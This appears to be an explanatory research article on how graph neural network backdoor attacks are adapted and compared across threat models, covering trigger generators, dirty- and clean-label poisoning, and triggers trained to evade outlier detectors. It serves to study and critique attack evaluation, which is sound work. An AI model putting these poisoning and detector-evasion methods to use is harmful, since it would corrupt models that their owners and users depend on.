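# Comparing published graph backdoor attacks fairly when each is adapted to a new setting

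## Graph backdoor attacks and why they must be altered before they can be compared

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine learning model for data that consists of things and the links between them, such as papers and citations or accounts and followers. A graph backdoor attack interferes with a GNN's training so that the model treats ordinary inputs normally but assigns any input containing a certain pattern (the trigger) to a class the attacker chose in advance (the target class). Researchers have published such attacks since 2020 and usually compare each new attack with earlier ones. They can seldom run the earlier attacks as published, because each has its own threat model, which describes what the attacker knows, can change and wants. These threat models differ so much that researchers have to alter most of the attacks before comparing them.

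The recent papers mostly test on node classification. Cora, a small benchmark, is a citation network of 2,708 papers in seven research areas. Each paper is a node, each citation is an edge, and the features of a node record which words from a fixed dictionary occur in the paper. Some nodes come with a label, the research area, and the model has to predict the area of other papers. A GNN does this in layers. At every layer it computes a new description of each node out of the node's current description and those of its neighbours. Yang, Li and Li (2024), in *Graph Neural Backdoor*, a survey of the field, write one such step as

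$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(W^{(l)} \cdot \phi\left(h_v^{(l)}, \{h_u^{(l)} : u \in N(v)\}\right)\right)$$

Here $h_v^{(l)}$ is the description of node $v$ at layer $l$ (initially its features), $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, $\phi$ is a rule for combining their descriptions, such as taking the mean, $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of learned weights and $\sigma$ is a fixed non-linear function. A classifier turns the last description into a label. After two layers, the prediction for a paper depends on everything within two steps of it in the graph, so an attacker who cannot edit the paper may still change how the model classifies it by linking new nodes to it.

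Graph classification applies the same methods to a collection of separate graphs. The model pools the descriptions of all the nodes in a graph and predicts one label for the whole graph, such as whether a molecule is toxic. Several of the best-known backdoor attacks originally targeted this task.

### The attack step by step

An attacker who poisons training data first chooses which training nodes to poison, usually a small number. *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) allows ten poisoned nodes on Cora and at most three nodes per trigger. These two limits form the attack budget.

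Next the attacker attaches a trigger to each chosen node. In node classification, the trigger is typically a few new nodes, with their own features and edges, connected to the poisoned node. The trigger can be the same for every poisoned node, but in more recent attacks a small neural network, called the generator, produces a trigger for each one based on its features. The attacker does not know which GNN the victim will use, so they usually train the generator against a surrogate model, a GNN that stands in for the victim's. They alternate between updating the surrogate on the poisoned graph and updating the generator so that the surrogate assigns triggered nodes to the target class. The attacker hopes that triggers that work on the surrogate will also work on the target model.

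Attacks also differ in how they treat labels. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker also sets the label of every poisoned node to the target class, regardless of the node's true class. Relabelling is so common that Yang and colleagues include it in their general description of the procedure. In a clean-label attack, the attacker leaves all labels unchanged and must therefore poison nodes that already belong to the target class.

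The victim now trains a model on the poisoned graph in the ordinary way. For the dirty-label attack of Zhang, Dai and colleagues, training amounts to minimising

$$\sum_{v_i \in V_L} \ell(f(v_i), y_i) + \sum_{v_i \in V_P} \ell(f(\tilde{v}_i), y_t)$$

where $f$ is the model, $\ell$ is a penalty for wrong predictions, $V_L$ is the set of labelled nodes with labels $y_i$, $V_P$ is the set of poisoned nodes, $\tilde{v}_i$ is node $v_i$ with its trigger attached, and $y_t$ is the target class. The poisoned nodes here come from the unlabelled part of the graph, so the attacker strictly speaking supplies a label where there was none. Zhang, Ma and Dai (2026), in *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks for Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*, give the clean-label counterpart. Its second sum is the same in effect, because a poisoned node's true label already is $y_t$; the only change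 in the first sum is that the poisoned nodes drop out of it. What differs is who is in $V_P$. With false labels, many poisoned nodes have nothing in common with the target class except the trigger, and the model has to use the trigger to get them "right". With true labels it can get them right from the node's own content and neighbours.

At test time, the attacker attaches a trigger to a chosen node to make the poisoned model assign that node to the target class. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test nodes that the model assigns to the target class. Clean accuracy is the poisoned model's accuracy on test nodes without a trigger. It should stay close to the accuracy of an unpoisoned model, or the victim may notice and decline to use the model.

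### The attacks that recur

Eight attacks turn up again and again in the comparisons, and their original forms vary more than the shared label "graph backdoor" suggests.

*Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2020) presents SBA, a subgraph-based attack on models that classify whole graphs. The attacker contributes some of the training graphs, as a malicious user could do with a crowdsourced dataset. In each one, the attacker picks a few nodes at random, replaces the connections among them with a fixed random pattern and changes the graph's label to the target class. The attacker needs no knowledge of the victim's GNN. The trigger adds no nodes and has no features of its own; in the experiments, each node's only feature was its degree, the number of connections it has. On a dataset of Twitter accounts, a trigger 30% of the size of an average graph caused the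 backdoored model to give the target label to 90% of test graphs from other classes, and clean accuracy fell by 0.03.

GTA, from *Graph Backdoor* (Xi, Pang and colleagues, 2020), assumes a different kind of access, in which the attacker alters the parameters of a pre-trained GNN and passes it on. The victim adds a classifier and fine-tunes the system for their own task, using training labels that the attacker never alters. The attacker has a sample of data from that task (often about 1% of the training data is enough) but does not know the classifier or how the victim will tune it. Without the classifier, the attacker cannot optimise the final predictions directly, so the attack changes the model's internal representations of graphs. It pushes triggered graphs from other classes towards graphs of the target class, and keeps clean graphs close to where the original model put them. A generator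 tailors the trigger to each graph, and the trigger replaces the most similar subgraph of the same size.

Xi and colleagues explain GTA for whole graphs and extend it to nodes. According to Yang and colleagues, the node version is meant to make the model assign the target class to every node within $K$ steps of the trigger, where $K$ is the number of layers. That is a broader aim than changing the prediction for only the node the trigger is attached to.

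Xu, Xue and Picek proposed EBA in *Explainability-based Backdoor Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks* (2021). The attacker starts with a trained GNN and its predictions, and decides where in the graph to put the trigger by running GNNExplainer, which scores how much each part of a graph contributed to a prediction. For node classification, according to Zhang, Ma and Dai, the attacker instead uses another explanation tool, GraphLIME, to find a node's most important features and overwrites them, without adding a trigger subgraph. Zhang, Ma and Dai are inconsistent about whether EBA changes training labels. Their main text lists it among the methods that originally relabel, but their table of threat models marks it as leaving training labels alone.

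UGBA was originally designed for node-level attacks, and its threat model has become somewhat standard. In *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2023), Dai, Lin and colleagues assume that the attacker can attach triggers and labels to a limited number of nodes before training, but does not know the target model or its architecture. The attacker selects representative nodes to poison, and a constraint on the trigger generator keeps each trigger's features similar to those of the node it is attached to, so a defender cannot remove triggers simply by cutting edges between dissimilar nodes.

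DPGBA assumes the same attacker but a different defender. Zhang, Dai and colleagues found that the triggers from UGBA and a node-level version of GTA stand out from ordinary data. On Pubmed, another citation network, an off-the-shelf outlier detector cut UGBA's success rate from 92.3% to zero. DPGBA therefore trains its generator against a detector until trigger nodes are hard to tell from ordinary ones. It picks the nodes to poison at random.

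The remaining three are clean-label attacks. Zhang, Ma and Dai consider these worth studying because, in practice, experts often annotate the training set and the owner keeps the annotations in a protected system, whereas anyone can register new accounts on a social network and connect them to others. ERBA (Xu and Picek, 2022) attacks whole graphs. It samples training graphs at random and uses random graphs as triggers, and Zhang, Ma and Dai regard it as a straightforward variant of SBA. ECGBA (Fan and Dai, 2024) attacks nodes, which it selects based on a surrogate model's errors, and uses a single node as the trigger. BA-Logic, which Zhang, Ma and Dai propose, selects target-class nodes about which a clean model is uncertain. It then trains a generator so that the trigger contributes more to the prediction than the node's clean neighbours do.

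| Attack | Year | Original task | Trigger | What the attacker controls | Training labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBA | 2020 | Whole graphs | Fixed random pattern of edges among existing nodes | Some training graphs | Changed to target class |
| GTA | 2020 | Whole graphs, extended to nodes | Generated subgraph that replaces part of the input | Parameters of a pre-trained model; a sample of task data | Victim's labels untouched |
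| EBA | 2021 | Whole graphs and nodes | Subgraph at a position an explainer picks; for nodes, overwritten features | Training data; a trained GNN to explain | Accounts conflict |
| ERBA | 2022 | Whole graphs | Random subgraph | Some training graphs | Unchanged |
| UGBA | 2023 | Nodes | Generated subgraph similar to its node | Triggers and labels on a limited number of nodes | Set to target class |
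| DPGBA | 2024 | Nodes | Generated subgraph that resembles clean data | Triggers and labels on a limited number of nodes | Set to target class |
| ECGBA | 2024 | Nodes | One generated node | Triggers on a limited number of nodes | Unchanged |
| BA-Logic | 2026 | Nodes, extended to graphs and edges | Generated subgraph that dominates the prediction | Triggers on a limited number of nodes | Unchanged |

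### Where a comparison as published breaks down

Two pairs of attacks in the table nearly share a threat model. UGBA and DPGBA give the attacker the same powers but differ in how they choose nodes and in the defence they are designed to evade. ECGBA and BA-Logic also give the attacker the same powers as each other, though one uses a single-node trigger and the other a three-node trigger. An experimenter can compare the two attacks within either pair largely as published, but comparing any other pair in the table requires altering at least one of the attacks.

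SBA poisons a fraction of the training graphs and changes their labels, which is impossible on Cora because Cora is a single graph. To run SBA there, an experimenter has to attach the random subgraph to individual nodes instead. The subgraph's nodes are new and need features, which the original design doesn't specify. Zhang, Dai and colleagues test two solutions. SBA-Samp copies features from nodes in the training graph, and SBA-Gen draws them from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of real nodes. Averaged over three target architectures, the success rates on Cora are 35.2% for SBA-Samp and 45.3% for SBA-Gen. They are 36.0% and 43.4% on the larger citation network OGB-arxiv, nearly equal on Pubmed, and both zero on the image network Flickr. The size of the Cora gap is uncertain because results vary widely between runs (for one architecture, SBA-Gen's success rate is 47.1% ±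 18.0). Still, the choice of features, which Zhang, Jia and colleagues never had to make, appears to change the success rate by several percentage points on some datasets, and all of these figures enter the literature as results for SBA.

GTA has changed more from its published form. In the threat-model table of Zhang, Ma and Dai, GTA alters training labels and does not manipulate existing nodes or edges, but the original 2020 attack replaces part of the input graph and leaves the victim's labels unchanged. The table does fit the version that later papers run as a baseline, in which the attacker poisons a training graph and the victim trains a model from scratch. Similarly, in the survey by Yang and colleagues, GTA's attacker controls the samples and the training loss but not the model, although in the original attack the attacker hands over a doctored model. (Perhaps "model" there means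 the architecture, which GTA does leave unchanged.) The later version keeps the idea of training a trigger generator and a model in alternation. That may well be the part worth comparing, but a row labelled "GTA" in a results table from 2024 or 2026 may not describe the published attack.

Moving an attack from graphs to nodes also tends to mean that the trigger is added to the graph instead of replacing part of it. *BadImplant* (2026), a paper on whole-graph attacks, treats this as a basic design choice, contrasting earlier attacks, which replace a subgraph of the input, with its own, which injects one and preserves the original structure. The choice plausibly affects success as well as stealth, because a trigger attached to a node has to outweigh all the evidence for the true class, some of which replacement would have removed.

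An adapted attack can keep very little of the original, as EBA shows. For their clean-label comparison, Zhang, Ma and Dai run a version they call EBA-C, in which GNNExplainer picks representative nodes of the target class and the trigger is a random subgraph with a density of 0.8 (the share of possible edges that are present). This differs from the original node-level EBA, which they describe as using GraphLIME and overwriting features. EBA-C is closer to the whole-graph EBA, applied to nodes. One reason for the change is that the BA-Logic threat model does not permit overwriting the features of existing nodes. But EBA-C's low scores, around 30% on most datasets, are very weak evidence about how well feature overwriting works.

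An adapted baseline is an existing attack re-implemented with changes so that it runs under a new paper's threat model. Zhang, Ma and Dai mark theirs with the suffix "-C", which many papers do not do, and describe in an appendix how they changed each one. The change to GTA, UGBA and DPGBA seems minimal. The attacker may poison only labelled nodes of the target class and may not alter their labels.

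On Pubmed, with a graph convolutional network (the most common type of GNN) as the target model, Zhang, Dai and colleagues report a success rate of 88.8% for GTA when the attacker can set labels. Zhang, Ma and Dai report 38.8% for GTA-C, which leaves labels unchanged. Some of the difference surely comes from the labels, but the experiments differ in other ways too. The later one poisons 100 nodes rather than 40, and holds back half of the nodes for testing rather than a fifth. Its poisoned nodes also necessarily come from a different part of the graph.

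When an altered attack scores badly, whether the attack or the alteration failed cannot be determined from the score alone. GTA's way of making triggers may be too weak to work without false labels, or it may be strong enough but have suffered from a choice of nodes or training settings that suited the old setting and that nobody revisited for the new one. Only the first would be a finding about GTA. If an adapted baseline does well, its core idea works in the new setting, whoever wrote the code, but if it does badly, a better adaptation might still work.

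## Which parts belong to the attack and which to the setting

To judge an adapted baseline, a reader has to know which parts come from the published attack and which from the new experiment. It helps to distinguish the threat model (what the attacker is able to do), the attack (what the attacker does with those abilities), and the protocol (how the experimenter tests the result).

### Powers, methods and tests

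The threat model for a graph backdoor attack specifies which of these the attacker may do: change training labels, edit the features or links of existing nodes, add new nodes, see the victim's model, or control how the victim trains it. The attack budget limits how far the attacker may use the permitted powers.

Yang, Li and Li use a coarser scheme in their survey. A white-box attacker has full access to the model and its training, a black-box attacker works from queries and some training samples, and a grey-box attacker falls in between. Their table of attacks records whether the attacker controls the samples, the model or the training loss. The table is too coarse for judging adaptations because it gives ERBA the same entry as CBAG, a 2024 attack on node classification. Both attackers control only the samples, but ERBA's inserts triggers without changing any labels, while CBAG's changes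 labels and not the graph.

An attack has up to four parts: a way of producing triggers, an objective the attacker optimises, a selection rule, and constraints such as UGBA's requirement that a trigger resemble the node it is attached to. Simple attacks lack some of these parts. For example, SBA has no objective to optimise.

The protocol covers the data split, the target class, the victim models and the number of runs. Zhang, Ma and Dai hide half of the nodes during training, always use class 0 as the target and attack three architectures in their main comparison. Xu, Xue and Picek test EBA's node-level attack by training on 20% of the nodes, targeting class 6 on Cora and attacking one architecture.

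Such choices can decide whether an attack is possible at all. Class 6 is the smallest in Cora, with 180 nodes, so a random 20% training set contains about 36 of them. EBA poisons 15% of the training set, or about 81 nodes. An attacker who may relabel can take those 81 from any class, but a clean-label attacker targeting class 6 has only about 36 to use. Removing relabelling from EBA's experiment would therefore also require changing the target class, the split or the poisoning budget.

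### Forced changes, repairs and options

A change to a published attack is forced if the new threat model rules out something the attack did. It is a repair if a forced change would otherwise leave the rest of the attack incoherent. Any other change is optional, meaning the experimenter could have left that part alone or altered it differently.

In *Transferable Graph Backdoor Attack*, Yang, De Vel and colleagues (2022) make all three kinds of change to GTA. They propose TRAP, an attack on whole-graph classification that uses a surrogate model's gradients to choose a few edges to add or delete in each poisoned graph. Their attacker can't touch the victim's model, whereas GTA's original attacker gives the victim an altered one, so the forced change is to make GTA work through the training data.

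GTA's trigger generator needs a model to train against, so Yang, De Vel and colleagues give it a surrogate. The attacker can also no longer pull the victim model's internal representations of triggered graphs towards the target class. To connect the trigger with that class, Yang, De Vel and colleagues instead attach triggers to graphs from other classes and relabel them as the target class. This gives GTA a power that its original attacker didn't use, so an adaptation can add powers as well as remove them.

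The remaining choices were optional, including the surrogate's architecture and a trigger size of five nodes on every dataset. Graphs average 17 nodes in the FRANKENSTEIN dataset and 782 in WinMal. When the target model has the same architecture as the surrogate, GTA succeeds 94% of the time on FRANKENSTEIN and 12% on WinMal. Trigger size may not fully explain the difference, since TRAP changes only five edges per graph and still reaches 76% on WinMal. But scaling the trigger with the graph, as the original SBA does, would have been just as legitimate and might have changed GTA's score.

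Repairs are easy to miss because the code usually runs without them. SNTBA, for example, attacks models that predict whether two nodes are linked. Its attacker takes unlinked pairs, connects a trigger node to both members and links the pair, so that the model learns to associate the trigger with a link. For their clean-label comparison, Zhang, Ma and Dai forbid the attacker to change whether a pair is linked. They say that they choose poisoned nodes from the target class, but the target in this task is a link. The attacker now needs to poison pairs that are already linked, because poisoning unlinked pairs would teach the model that the trigger means *no* link. SNTBA's success rate of 89.62% on the CS dataset suggests that the experimenters did use linked pairs, but somebody who re-implemented the attack from the description alone might not.

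### Four conventions for adapting an attack

If an experimenter runs the earlier attack as published, with all its original powers, nobody can suspect them of weakening it. A win by a new attack with fewer powers is then strong evidence for the new attack, but a loss doesn't show which method is better, because the difference in powers could explain it. Often the earlier attack can't be run as published, as with SBA on Cora. A lack of public code can also prevent a comparison, which is why Xu, Xue and Picek didn't compare EBA with SBA or GTA.

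A second convention is to make the smallest edit that lets the attack run, as in the clean-label versions GTA-C, UGBA-C and DPGBA-C. The experimenter makes few decisions, can state them in a sentence and has little room to favour one side. But the edited attack keeps parts that were designed to rely on an ability the attacker no longer has. The results therefore measure how well the existing attack works without that ability, not how good its central idea is.

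The experimenter can instead re-optimise the attack for the new setting, reconsidering its selection rule, objective and hyperparameters. This gives the older attack its best chance. But someone has to judge how much effort is enough, with no obvious stopping point, and that person usually has a rival attack to promote. BA-Logic trains a generator and a surrogate in alternation, as GTA and UGBA do, and takes its similarity constraint from UGBA. It differs in its selection rule and in the loss term that makes triggers outweigh a node's clean neighbours. Someone who re-optimised UGBA thoroughly for clean labels might arrive at something very like BA-Logic, and the comparison would then have no separate baseline.

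Finally, the experimenter can exchange components between attacks. In an appendix, Zhang, Ma and Dai give six earlier attacks BA-Logic's selection rule. Averaged over three victim architectures on Cora, ECGBA's success rate rises from 34.8% to 56.8%, while UGBA-C's rises only from 68.3% to 68.9%. ECGBA's original selection rule apparently accounted for a good part of its low score, while UGBA-C's accounted for almost none. The other three conventions can't separate the effects of an attack's components this way. The drawback is that an attack's components may be designed for each other, and the hybrid is not a published attack.

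The choice of which component to exchange also matters. Zhang, Ma and Dai say their main contribution is the loss term, not the selection rule, but they report no run that adds the loss term to an earlier attack. Adding it to UGBA-C would test whether it helps outside BA-Logic.

### The adaptations in the BA-Logic comparison

Zhang, Ma and Dai describe nearly every adaptation in a short note, so readers can sort the changes. Besides the graph attacks, they adapt two clean-label attacks on video classifiers: UAT, by Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2020), and OPS-GFS, by Guo, Tondi and Barni (2023). They also adapt LB, another attack on link prediction.

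| Attack | Forced change | Repair | Optional or unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA-C, UGBA-C, DPGBA-C | No relabelling | Poison only target-class nodes | Little, apart from tuning |
| ERBA | Attach triggers to nodes; at most three nodes per trigger | Give the new nodes features | Which features; density of links |
| EBA-C | No relabelling; no overwriting of features | Use another kind of trigger; poison only target-class nodes | Random graph of density 0.8; explainer selects nodes |
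| SNTBA, LB | No change to whether a pair is linked | Poison pairs already in the target state | The notes mention only target-class nodes |
| OPS-GFS | No colour or time in a graph | Put the trigger in node features | Cosine pattern on the 30% least important nodes |
| UAT | No video frames | Put the trigger in node features | How far the experimenters optimised the pattern |

The adapted version of ERBA attaches its random graph to single nodes of the target class instead of inserting it into whole graphs. The limit of three trigger nodes is a forced change because it is part of the new setting, but it affects ERBA more than attacks that learn their triggers. A random graph can serve as a trigger if its pattern of links is distinctive, and three nodes have only three possible links between them, which gives $2^3 = 8$ patterns. Several of these are the same pattern with the nodes renamed.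 Most of what the model could recognise must therefore come from the new nodes' features, which the note on ERBA doesn't specify.

ERBA's success rate is 18–19% on Cora and zero on Flickr. Zhang, Dai and colleagues also got zero on Flickr with both of their node-level versions of SBA, in which the attacker can set labels. The clean-label restriction is therefore probably not the main problem on Flickr, where random triggers of this size seem to fail with or without it.

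#### When the name no longer fits

EBA changed the most. The original paper is about where to put a trigger. For node classification, Xu, Xue and Picek set 10% of a node's features to 1. On Cora, the attack succeeds 86.0% of the time when those features are chosen at random, 84.1% when they are the ones GraphLIME ranks most important, and 84.2% when they are the ones it ranks least important. Using an explainer to choose the position therefore doesn't make the attack more successful. Xu et al. recommend the least important features because they expect a defender to be less likely to notice the trigger there.

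EBA-C replaces EBA's feature trigger with the random graph that EBA uses only for whole graphs, and takes the graph's density from SBA. Xu, Xue and Picek use the explainer to place the trigger, while Zhang, Ma and Dai use it to decide which nodes to poison. So EBA-C has SBA's kind of trigger and a selection rule that the EBA paper did not propose.

*Rethinking the Trigger-injecting Position in Graph Backdoor Attack* (2023) treats subgraphs and subsets of node features as two different kinds of trigger. An adapted attack can switch from one kind to the other and still keep its original name, since a new threat model may force the switch. A more useful test is whether the part originally presented as new is still there and does the same job. GTA-C passes because its generator still tailors a trigger to each node. ERBA also passes, though the three-node limit constrains it heavily. EBA-C fails,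 and "random trigger on explainer-selected nodes" would describe it better, because the suffix "-C" suggests that only the treatment of labels has changed.

Exchanging the selection rules gives another reason to doubt what EBA-C measures. When both use BA-Logic's rule, EBA-C and ERBA should be nearly the same attack, because each attaches a random graph to nodes chosen in the same way. Yet EBA-C succeeds 34.2% of the time on Flickr and ERBA 4.7%, and on Arxiv the rates are 31.1% and 0.01%. Since the selection rule is the same, the triggers must differ, perhaps in density, size or features, but the notes don't give enough detail to tell which.

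Researchers who adapt their own attack can more easily separate it from its setting, because they know which part they consider essential. *Heterogeneous Graph Backdoor Attack* (2025) proposes a relation-based trigger for graphs with several types of nodes and links, and extends it to ordinary graphs. For whole-graph classification, the attacker connects the three nodes with the lowest betweenness centrality, meaning they lie on the fewest shortest paths between other nodes. For node classification, the attacker picks one such node and links it to others. In both versions, the attacker makes the trigger by adding links between existing nodes, so the trigger is still relation-based.

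#### Two attacks from video

OPS-GFS poisons target-class videos that a surrogate model misclassifies, suppresses the features that would reveal their true class, and adds a trigger that varies the colour slightly over time, which people hardly notice. The method of choosing samples transfers easily to graphs, since a surrogate can misclassify them just as well. The trigger is harder to transfer because a static graph has no time axis and people don't view it as they do a video. Zhang, Ma and Dai instead apply a cosine pattern to the features of unimportant nodes, and suggest that the missing time dimension may have limited the attack's performance.

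UAT's trigger is a single pattern that the attacker optimises to push videos from other classes towards the target class. For the graph version, Zhang, Ma and Dai describe setting the features of unimportant nodes at random, but they don't mention optimising them afterwards. If they left that step out, the trigger is no longer adversarial in the original sense. Even so, one version of the adapted UAT reaches 95.17% on the molecule dataset NCI1, slightly above BA-Logic's 94.38%, and 90.15% on MUTAG, where BA-Logic reaches 92.17%. (The lead on NCI1 means little. Elsewhere in the paper, BA-Logic scores 96.19% on the same dataset, with a clean accuracy of 62.08% instead of 80.39%.)

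An adapted baseline can thus be strong without being faithful, though EBA-C is neither. A strong baseline is enough to show that BA-Logic performs well against serious competition, even if it isn't faithful to the attack it is named after. But showing that a published attack fails on graphs requires a faithful version of that attack.

### Declining to adapt

An experimenter can also refuse to adapt earlier attacks. Dai and Sun (2024), in *A Clean-graph Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks with Poisoned Label Only*, propose CBAG for an attacker who can change training labels but not the graph, such as a dishonest annotator. The attacker first looks for features that are unusually common in the target class, by computing

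$$x_s = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i:\,y_i=y_t} x_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the feature vector of training node $i$, $y_i$ its label, $y_t$ the target class, $m$ the number of training nodes in that class and $N$ the number of all training nodes. The features with the largest values in $x_s$ become the trigger. The attacker then finds nodes from other classes that already have high values for these features and relabels them as the target class. At test time, the attacker activates the backdoor by raising the same features of a node to the highest feature value in the graph.

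Dai and Sun judged that earlier attacks on node classification couldn't run in this setting, because all of them modify the graph during training. They compared CBAG only with CBAG-R, a variant of their own that picks the trigger features at random. With 5% of the training nodes poisoned, the success rates are:

| Dataset | CBAG | CBAG-R |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 99.83% | 93.60% |
| Pubmed | 98.30% | 95.02% |
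| CiteSeer | 96.80% | 53.32% |
| Cora_ML | 91.30% | 28.75% |

In this comparison, a poor adaptation doesn't count against earlier attacks. The comparison measures the value of one component, the choice of features, which matters a great deal on CiteSeer and Cora_ML and much less on Cora and Pubmed. It can't show whether CBAG improves on earlier work.

The refusal is reasonable for GTA and UGBA, because their generators produce subgraphs and the attacker can't add anything to the training graph. It is less convincing for EBA, whose node-level attack already uses features as the trigger and relabels the poisoned nodes. The label-only setting forces only one change to EBA. The attacker can't write the trigger into training nodes, so they would have to look for nodes that already have high values for the chosen features, as CBAG does. The adapted EBA would differ from CBAG mainly in how it picks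 features. With random features, one of the three options that Xu, Xue and Picek tested, it would be close to CBAG-R. So Dai and Sun arguably ran an adapted version of EBA without calling it that, and could have run another by letting GraphLIME pick the features.

### Does beating a more powerful attacker make a comparison fair?

Zhang, Ma and Dai defend the fairness of their comparison with a table of threat models for twelve earlier attacks. For each attack, the table shows whether the attacker manipulates existing nodes or edges, alters labels, knows or controls the defender's data cleaning, and injects triggers. They conclude that ten attacks make stronger assumptions than BA-Logic and that the other two, ERBA and ECGBA, make the same assumptions.

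If an attack wins with fewer powers than its rivals, its advantage can't come from those powers, but this argument holds only if the rivals keep their powers during the contest. In the experiments, GTA, UGBA and DPGBA are not allowed to relabel, EBA can neither relabel nor overwrite features, and the link attacks cannot change whether a pair is linked. BA-Logic therefore beats only restricted versions of these attacks, under rules that it was designed for and they were not. Making the rules equal is a sensible way to compare attacks, but the fairness of the comparison then depends on how well the experimenters adapted each one, which the threat-model table doesn't show.

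The ranking in the table is also less clear than it looks. UGBA's attacker can do everything BA-Logic's can and can also relabel, so UGBA's assumptions are stronger. But EBA's attacker, according to the table, edits existing nodes and doesn't inject triggers, while BA-Logic's does the reverse, so neither attacker has all the capabilities of the other. Zhang, Ma and Dai argue that injection is easier in practice, which is plausible for social networks but harder to apply to a dataset of molecules. When they extend BA-Logic to whole graphs such as molecules, it replaces nodes of a training graph with the trigger, although their threat model forbids manipulating existing nodes.

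The table has no column for access to the victim's model or control over training, although GTA's original attacker alters a model's parameters and Xu, Xue and Picek describe their attacker as doing so too. The column for data cleaning does not distinguish between the attacks, because none of them has that power.

At least the entry for EBA's labels in the BA-Logic paper's table is wrong. Xu, Xue and Picek state that EBA's attacker relabels poisoned samples in both whole-graph and node classification, which agrees with the main text of the BA-Logic paper.

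For TRAP, the error is in the adaptation note, where TRAP is described as a clean-label attack. The table correctly lists it as altering labels, since Yang, De Vel and colleagues sample graphs from outside the target class and change their labels to the target class. The mistake can hide the need for a repair, even though the adapted version poisons only target-class graphs, whose labels don't need changing. TRAP picks the edge changes that most reduce the surrogate's loss for the target label. In a graph from another class, these changes push the prediction towards the target class. In a target-class graph, the surrogate usually predicts the target class already, so the changes mostly strengthen existing evidence. At test time, the attacker again has to change graphs from other classes, and the useful edge changes may differ considerably from those in the training data. Zhang, Ma and Dai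 mention no change to TRAP's objective, and someone who thought of TRAP as a clean-label attack would have had no reason to reconsider it.

The argument from stronger assumptions could still work if the experimenters compared UGBA with false labels to BA-Logic without them, using the same data split and budget. This comparison would not require adapting UGBA, and BA-Logic might well win. On Pubmed with 40 poisoned nodes, Zhang, Ma and Dai report a success rate of 95.44% for BA-Logic, while Zhang, Dai and colleagues reported 92.3% for UGBA, which could also set labels. The three-point difference is only weak evidence because the two experiments split the data differently.

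## What an attack loses when it may not change labels

A ban on relabelling changes one symbol in the loss that the victim minimises. Suppose the attacker attaches triggers to a set $V_P$ of training nodes that already have labels. If the attacker may relabel them, the victim minimises

$$L_{\text{dirty}} = \sum_{v_i \in V_L \setminus V_P} \ell(f(v_i), y_i) + \sum_{v_i \in V_P} \ell(f(\tilde{v}_i), y_t)$$

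and if not,

$$L_{\text{clean}} = \sum_{v_i \in V_L \setminus V_P} \ell(f(v_i), y_i) + \sum_{v_i \in V_P} \ell(f(\tilde{v}_i), y_i)$$

The symbols are the same as in the earlier loss, and the two lines differ only in the last label. A clean-label attacker poisons only target-class nodes, for which $y_i = y_t$, so the formulas coincide in practice. Any drop in the attack's effectiveness therefore comes from poisoning different nodes.

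### How little a correct label teaches about the trigger

A logistic model with two classes shows how much the choice of nodes matters. The model adds up the evidence for the target class in a score $s$ and gives that class the probability $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. A poisoned node's own features and neighbours contribute $m$ to the score (its natural margin), and the trigger contributes $w$, which starts at zero and is learned in training. If the node has the target label, the loss is $-\log \sigma(m+w)$, and each training step raises $w$ in proportion to the residual error, $1-\sigma(m+w)$.

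The model gives a target-class node with $m = 3$ the right label with a probability of about 0.95, which leaves a residual error of about 0.05. A node from the other class with $m = -3$ is classified equally well, but if the attacker flips its label, its residual error is about 0.95. The mislabelled node therefore pushes $w$ upwards $e^3 \approx 20$ times as strongly.

The ratio grows during training. To flip a test node with a margin of $-3$, the trigger needs a weight above 3. By the time $w$ reaches 3, the residual error on the correctly labelled node has shrunk to about 0.002, while on the mislabelled node it is still 0.5. If the training steps are very small and nothing else changes, the time it takes to reach a weight $w$ is proportional to

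$$t(w) = w + e^{m}(e^{w} - 1)$$

For $w = 3$, the time is about 4 with the flipped label and 386 with the true one, so the clean-label attack needs almost a hundred times as long. In the time a node with the flipped label takes to bring the trigger's weight to 3, a node with the true label brings it to only 0.17.

A real GNN learns the natural features and the trigger together, which reduces the difference between clean-label and label-changing attacks. At the start of training, every margin is near zero and the residual error is about 0.5 under either label, so a clean-label trigger gets a large gradient until the model has learned the class. Margins also vary between nodes. A target-class node that a clean model misclassifies produces as large a gradient as a mislabelled one, which is why ECGBA and BA-Logic look for such nodes.

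The pull is also proportional to the size of the trigger's features. Zhang, Dai and colleagues point out that UGBA's similarity constraint limits the direction of a trigger's feature vector but not its length, and that the generator therefore produces large features. Large features should also help an attack that uses no false labels.

Xing, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A clean-label graph backdoor attack method in node classification task*, similarly explain that clean-label attacks are weak because the features that reliably mark a node's class compete with the trigger. Attacks on image classifiers often distort those features to make the model rely on the trigger, which amounts to lowering $m$. Xing and colleagues reject this for graphs because distorted nodes would no longer resemble their neighbours.

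### What else has to change

GTA, UGBA and DPGBA tune their trigger generators against a surrogate, which is a useful stand-in for the victim only if it learns triggers about as readily. In the original UGBA and DPGBA, the surrogate trains on poisoned nodes with the target label, just as the victim does. If an experimenter forbids relabelling in the final poisoned graph but leaves it in the surrogate's training, the surrogate learns the trigger almost at once, like the model above with $w = 3$, while the victim barely learns it. The generator stops improving once the surrogate puts triggered nodes in the target class, so its triggers remain too weak for the victim. The attack would then score badly because of the mismatch between surrogate and victim, not because of its design.

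Restricting $V_P$ to the target class before the generator starts training, rather than filtering the nodes afterwards, avoids most of this, because the surrogate's poisoned nodes then already have correct labels. A smaller mismatch can remain. In the UGBA paper, Dai, Lin and colleagues keep all of $V_L$ in the surrogate's first sum, which is harmless as long as the poisoned nodes lie outside $V_L$. If they lie inside it, the surrogate's loss counts each of them twice, with and without its trigger, while the victim trains only on the triggered copy. Zhang, Ma and Dai remove the poisoned nodes from the first sum for BA-Logic, but they do not say whether they do the same for GTA-C, UGBA-C and DPGBA-C, so it is unclear exactly what those surrogates trained on.

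#### Extra labels

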